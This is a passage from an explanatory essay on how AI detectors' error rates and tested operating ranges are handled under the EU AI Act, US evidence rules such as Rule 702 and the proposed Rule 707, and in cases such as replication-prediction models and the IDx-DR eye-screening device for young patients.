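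| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as biometrics and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The transparency rules already cover some detectors. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists emotion recognition and systems that sort people by biometric features. But people who are notified that such a system is operating don't learn from the notice how often it is wrong.

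Other older systems fall under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly after the relevant start date. A private company could therefore keep using an unchanged detector for years without receiving the information that Article 13 requires.

### Evidence in US courts

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. Judges also often consider a method's known or potential error rate.

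The requirement that a method be reliably applied matters most for the operating regime. A method can be sound in general but untested on evidence like that in the case, as in the dispute over DNA mixtures. Suppose an expert says that software matched a blurred CCTV image to a defendant. Tests on sharp portraits would support the general method, but a judge could still exclude the match because those tests do not show that the software works on blurred images.

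State courts have their own rules for admitting evidence. In March 2024 a judge in Washington State excluded a mobile phone video that the defence in a murder trial had enhanced with AI. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. Washington's test for new scientific evidence is whether experts in the field generally accept the method, and the judge found that forensic video experts did not.

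Rule 702 leaves a gap when no expert testifies. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents law professor Jeffrey Bellin's argument that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin looks to hearsay law for a solution.

A federal committee had proposed another solution, Rule 707. Stone explains in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* that it would hold machine-generated evidence to the same standard as expert testimony. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers. Its note told judges to consider whether anyone had validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, and so whether the case fell within the tested range.

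Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, on machine-generated evidence, has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. The American Bar Association called the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and in June its parent committee sent it back for revision and further study. The advisory committee planned to hold a small conference on the draft that autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

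The redundancy objection is convincing when an expert testifies, but it does not address Bellin's example of the police officer. Both rules would also come too late for some people, because federal evidence rules do not govern arrest warrants. A face match can therefore lead to an arrest before anyone has to show that the software works on that kind of picture.

### When the purpose changes

The AI Act also covers some changes of purpose. Suppose a company sells a text detector for sorting web pages, and a university starts using it to catch cheating in exams, a use the Act lists as high-risk. Under *Article 25*, the university would become the provider, with a provider's duties. The company would have to tell the university about the detector's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that the detector was not to be turned into a high-risk system. CERRE's *Evolving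 AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that intended purpose is harder to determine for general-purpose AI.

The philosopher Carole Lee explains why such changes are easy to miss. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, discusses AI tools that assess research and warns against "inference by false ascent", which works as follows:

1. Someone designs a measure for a specific purpose.
2. People start describing it as a measure of something more abstract.
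3. The abstract description covers other purposes, so people use the measure for those as well, even if it is unreliable for them.

Librarians originally used the journal impact factor to decide which journals to buy. People came to see it as a measure of "scientific impact" and then used it to judge individual articles and authors.

Lee's main case is a set of models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi built to predict whether a study's findings will replicate. They trained the models on 96 psychology studies that other researchers had repeated. On 317 further studies, the models were 65% to 78% accurate. A replication counted as successful if the team that ran it said so, which nearly always meant a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original.

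By that measure, 39% of the replications succeeded in the project that supplied the training data. When researchers combined the original and new data, 68% of the studies showed a significant effect in the original direction. Yang and colleagues described their models as predicting "replicability" and suggested that the models could improve confidence in findings. Lee argues that the combined data are a better guide to how much confidence a claim deserves.

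A detector of unreliable findings that perfectly predicted the replication teams' verdicts would flag 61% of the studies, but only 32% fail by the combined measure. If both figures describe the same studies, at least 29 of every 61 flags, or nearly half, would be wrong for the new purpose, even though the detector made no mistakes for its original one.

Lee accepts that a tool may prove reliable for its second purpose too, and that experts can disagree about which measure suits that purpose. For example, someone who thinks journals publish too many inflated results might reasonably distrust the original data and rely only on the replications. Lee recommends open criticism among scientists, who should have public venues for it, share standards and respond to objections. This does not guarantee agreement, but it would make disputes about purpose public.

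Under the AI Act, by contrast, the provider writes the intended purpose. A phrase like "detects AI-written text" could seem to cover both an editor's first look at a manuscript and a disciplinary hearing. The definition for IDx-DR is much harder to read so broadly because it specifies the disease, the patients and the camera.

### People left out of the tests

Narrow limits can withhold a useful tool from people whom the testers left out. IDx-DR's age limit is a good example, because Wolf and colleagues have since tested the device on 310 people aged 5 to 21 with diabetes. They reported in 2021 that the false positive rate was about 21%, twice the rate in the adult trial. The true positive rate was 86%, but so few participants had diabetic retinopathy that the 95% confidence interval ran from 42% to nearly 100%. If 2% of young patients had retinopathy, only about 8% of those flagged would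 have it at those rates.

Those figures seem to justify the age limit, but keeping to it would probably have left most of the patients in one trial without an eye exam for at least six months. In 2024, Wolf and colleagues published a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21. They offered one group an AI eye exam at the diabetes clinic and referred the other to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the second.

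Doctors can already use the device outside its label, so the limit restricts the maker's claims more than patients' access. But a cautious clinic may still refuse to use it on children, and a less cautious one may use it and quote the adult error rates to a child's parents. The limit also gives makers a reason to test more people. A company that could promote its device for children after testing only adults would have little incentive to run a trial on children.

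The objection is also weaker when the person being examined has little to gain. A false alarm from IDx-DR sends a child to a specialist, which may be worthwhile if the child was due an eye exam anyway. Someone whom police wrongly match in a face search gains nothing and may be arrested. The OECD's approach can reflect this difference because it allows more uncertainty for some purposes than for others. A regulator following it could let clinics use IDx-DR on children if each child's result included the 21% false positive rate and a warning that the true positive rate was still uncertain.
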